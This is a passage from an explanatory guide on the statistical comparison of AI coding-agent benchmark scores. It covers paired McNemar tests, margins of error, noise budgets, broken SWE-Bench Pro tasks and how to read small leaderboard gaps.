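| 9 | ±1.4 | 81% | 29% |
| 36 | ±0.7 | Over 99% | 81% |

If two agents are each run once, one that is truly 2 points better scores lower 17% of the time. Its lead passes the significance test only if the observed gap is at least 4.2 points, more than double the true gap. Small experiments that report only significant gains therefore tend to exaggerate them.

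Some teams repeat only the baseline to save money. Hu and colleagues ran most of their modified agents once and called a change in score robust if it exceeded 1.90 times the baseline's standard deviation. This threshold ranged from 1.65 to 7.60 points on samples of 100 or 200 tasks. But three baseline runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the rule treats it as exact. A modification with no effect would therefore exceed the threshold, in either direction, about 24% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

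The standard deviations estimated from three baseline runs are rough. One agent scored 78.0%, 71.5% and 76.0% on 200 tasks, a standard deviation of 3.33 points. If the tasks are independent, the true standard deviation at that average pass rate can't exceed about 3.05 points. Another agent's standard deviation was 0.87 points, so a change of four tasks counted as robust. Estimating the variation from pass/fail results on individual tasks would have given more stable thresholds.

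### Pairing the results by task

Two scores alone don't show how often the agents disagreed. Suppose A and B each ran once, with these invented results:

| | B solved the task | B failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| A solved the task | 295 | 55 |
| A failed the task | 65 | 85 |

The 380 tasks on which the agents got the same verdict don't show which is better, so McNemar's test, the standard paired test for pass/fail results, uses only the other 120. If the agents were equally good, A would be as likely as B to pass each of these tasks. A split at least as uneven as 65 to 55 would then occur about 41% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that B is better. To bring that probability below 5%, B would need a split of at least 72 to 48, a lead of 4.8 points.

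The number of disagreements also gives an approximate margin of 1.96 × √120 / 500, or ±4.3 points. This margin covers both the choice of tasks and random variation between runs. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of tasks would give ±5.6 points. Pairing narrows the margin because subtracting the results task by task removes the effect of tasks that are hard for both agents. Wang gives examples in which pairing can detect differences several times smaller.

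Strong agents tend to solve the same tasks, so pairing helps most where scores are close. Among SWE-bench Verified entries that solved at least 370 tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the stronger agent in a typical pair solved 93.5% of the weaker agent's tasks. If each agent's successes had been spread randomly across the tasks, the figure would have been 77.4%.

With several runs, the evaluator first averages each agent's results on each task:

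```python
from math import sqrt
from statistics import mean, stdev

def paired_difference(a, b):
    # a[i] and b[i] hold the two agents' verdicts on task i
    d = [mean(y) - mean(x) for x, y in zip(a, b)]
    return mean(d), 1.96 * stdev(d) / sqrt(len(d))
```

The second number is the margin for new tasks of the same kind. If A and B each ran five times and were as similar as the 120 disagreements suggest, that margin would be about ±2.1 points. The interval for B's lead over A would run from −0.1 to 4.1 points for new tasks and from 0.1 to 3.9 for the same tasks. The evaluator could then conclude that B is better on this benchmark, but not quite that it would be better on other tasks of the same kind.

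These calculations assume that luck on one task is independent of luck on another. Jarmak cites a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared identical neural networks for language processing, retrained from different random starting points, and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, when 5% would be normal. One lucky start could improve many answers at once. A coding agent attempts each task separately, so its luck is less likely to carry across tasks, but a slow model service can still lower the score of a whole run. Alternating the agents' runs over several days reduces the risk that a slowdown affects only one agent.

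### Whether the difference is large enough

An interval can exclude zero and still leave the decision open. If the evaluator decided in advance that only a gain of 2 points would justify switching from A to B, the possible results are:

| Interval for B's lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 5.0 points | B is better by enough to switch |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | B is better, but perhaps not by enough |
| −2.2 to 6.2 | The comparison can't settle the question |
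| −0.7 to 1.1 | Any difference is too small to justify switching |

Evaluators often report the third result as "no difference", which is wrong because B could still be 6 points better. Only the fourth result supports treating the agents as equivalent for this decision.

If more runs would cost too much, the team can choose on other grounds, such as price. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that resolving the differences they saw between scaffolds on their flight-delay task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, but at list prices one run cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code on the same model service. A team that only needs one good program needs far fewer runs. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, typically raised the AUC by 0.0081 over a single attempt, close to the average gain from moving to the larger model.

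### A lead that disappeared on repetition

Jarmak built CodeProbe, a tool that turns a repository's merged pull requests into evaluation tasks, and used it to compare two agent configurations on five tasks. In the first comparison, one configuration's mean score was 0.054 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.300 higher on one task, which alone added 0.060 (0.300 / 5) to the difference in means, more than the whole lead.

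Jarmak then ran each configuration three times and averaged the repeats for each task. The lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had produced the advantage, both configurations scored 0.800 in every repeat. The original gap came from an unusually low score for the trailing configuration.

The new interval excludes a lead anywhere near 0.054 on these tasks, but it doesn't prove that the configurations are equal. Jarmak limits the conclusion to the five tasks. The case also shows why an evaluator should look at the difference on each task before relying on an average. If one task supplies the whole lead, rerunning that task is a quick first check, but the evaluator should then repeat every task before reporting a new score, because selective reruns would bias it.

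### A noise budget

A noise budget lists each source of error with its size, so that the evaluator can work on the largest first. The table uses a 500-task benchmark with one run per agent, and takes the resource effect from Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Source | Effect on one score | Effect on the difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks that accept correct work nine times in ten | Standard deviation under 0.1 points | Standard deviation of about 0.1 | Repair the tests or vote over several gradings |
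| Seven tasks that always fail | Up to 1.4 points too low | Usually near zero, at most 1.4 | Repair or remove the tasks |
| Agent variation | Standard deviation of 1.5 | Standard deviation of 2.1 | More runs |
| 25 crashes, dropped for one agent and failed for the other | 3.7 points between the two rules | Up to 3.7 | One crash rule |
| Unmatched resources | Up to 6 points | Up to 6 | Matched limits |

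Repairing the two flaky tests would add almost no precision, because agent variation is so much larger than the variation they cause. The seven failing tasks, however, lower the two scores unequally if only one agent could have solved them. In the worst case, the better agent could have solved all seven and the other none, which removes 1.4 points from a 2-point lead.

The margin of error doesn't reflect systematic errors. Five runs of each agent would give ±1.9 points even if extra memory gave one agent a 6-point advantage. Evaluators should therefore match the settings first and spend the remaining money on repeated runs. Smaller shifts matter only for close decisions. For example, when Ding and colleagues re-executed old patches, a few verdicts changed but the best agents kept their positions.

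### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Running a benchmark more times does not remove the error caused by broken tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its own environment, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers assessed each flagged task, and 249 (34.1% of the 731) were judged broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

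OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- Tests that demand details of the implementation that the instruction never mentioned.
- Instructions that omit a requirement and give the agent no reasonable way to infer it.
- Tests that check too little and accept incomplete work.
- Instructions that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

Agents can sometimes pass broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, an agent scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It might have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the published fix or benefited from a weak test.

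A 2-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is about 15 tasks, and about 219 tasks are broken, so faulty tasks could account for the whole lead. An evaluator with a list of suspect tasks can compute the difference with and without them, and should distrust a lead that disappears when those tasks are excluded. Repairing tasks can also change how agents rank, as it did on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI had urged developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew that advice after the audit.

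### The three-point rule

Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until the evaluators have documented and matched their settings. It bases this on a variation of just under 2 points in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores across moderate resource settings, plus another 1 to 2 points of ordinary statistical uncertainty.

The second figure is too low for most published scores. At a pass rate of 50%, a simple 95% margin of ±2 points requires about 2,400 independent trials, or 27 runs of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. By the same calculation, a single run has a margin of about ±10 points.

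The rule is therefore too lax for small benchmarks and single runs. Even with matched settings, one run each on 500 tasks can't establish a 3.5-point lead if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. A 3-point threshold is also too low for larger mismatches. In Anthropic's own experiment, scores under the strictest and most generous resource settings differed by 6 points. In the experiments by Buchanan and colleagues, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points.

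Shortening the rule to "ignore gaps under 3 points" makes it too strict. With matched settings and ten runs each, the margin in the 500-task example is ±1.3 points, so a 2-point lead is convincing on those tasks. Anthropic's full rule allows for this because it applies only until the settings match. Resource differences also matter less on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

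A better threshold adds the margin from luck to the largest plausible effect of any mismatch. The rows for 89 tasks assume a 50% pass rate and an agent as consistent as the one in the 500-task example:

| Comparison | Margin from luck | Possible resource effect | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, ten runs each, matched settings | 1.3 points | 0 | 1.3 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each, matched settings | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
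| 500 SWE-bench tasks, one run each, memory unknown | 4.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 89 tasks, five runs each, moderately different resources | 4.8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 89 tasks, five runs each, strict limits against none | 4.8 | 6 | 10.8 |

Adding the two effects in full gives a cautious threshold, because chance and the resource mismatch will sometimes shift the score difference in opposite directions. The table covers only resource mismatches, so different scaffolds or crash rules would raise the threshold further.

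### When only two single-run scores exist

Readers often have only two published scores. If the settings match and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent that leads by 2 points is about 83% likely to be better on those tasks. This assumes the reader had no prior reason to expect a small gap rather than a large one. The probability is lower if competing agents are usually close together, or if a developer published the best of several runs. The gap is a reason to try the leading agent first, but not to pay much more for it.

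A reader who doesn't know the standard deviation can use the largest value that independent tasks allow. The margin on the difference is then ±5.7 points at pass rates around 70% on 500 tasks, and almost ±15 points at 50% on 89 tasks. A gap larger than the margin is unlikely to be luck, although a different scaffold or time limit could explain it.

Published results for each task allow a more sensitive test. In the leaderboard data that Liu and colleagues analysed, the top two entries had both solved 396 of 500 tasks, but each had solved 18 that the other had not. They applied McNemar's test to the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries in the top 30 and found no significant difference in any of them. The median pair differed by one task in total score but had different results on 61 tasks. With 61 such tasks, a lead must reach 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points, to be significant. Entries up to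 five places apart were also too close to separate.

Removing the tasks that all the leading agents solve or all fail would not help to distinguish neighbouring entries, because the test already ignores tasks on which a pair agrees. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty entries differed, the spread of the top thirty scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still distinguished no neighbouring pair. On the full SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, the same test distinguished 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

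Readers who compare many agents can also expect false alarms, since one in twenty comparisons between equal agents will look significant. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly when Liu and colleagues tested each pair alone, but only 41 did after they corrected for the number of tests. They suggest publishing tiers instead of strict ranks. Their method gave three tiers without the correction and two with it, and agents in the same tier are not necessarily equal. Because each entry had only one run, they could not separate lasting differences between agents from run-to-run variation.

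*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents extend web applications over ten successive requests, shows how to report scores that are too close to rank. It lists Fable 5 at 0.694 and Kimi K3 at 0.684 without ranking one above the other. Fable 5's score had a standard deviation of only 0.004 over three runs, but other models' standard deviations reached 0.043, and Kimi K3 ran only once, so its variation is unknown.
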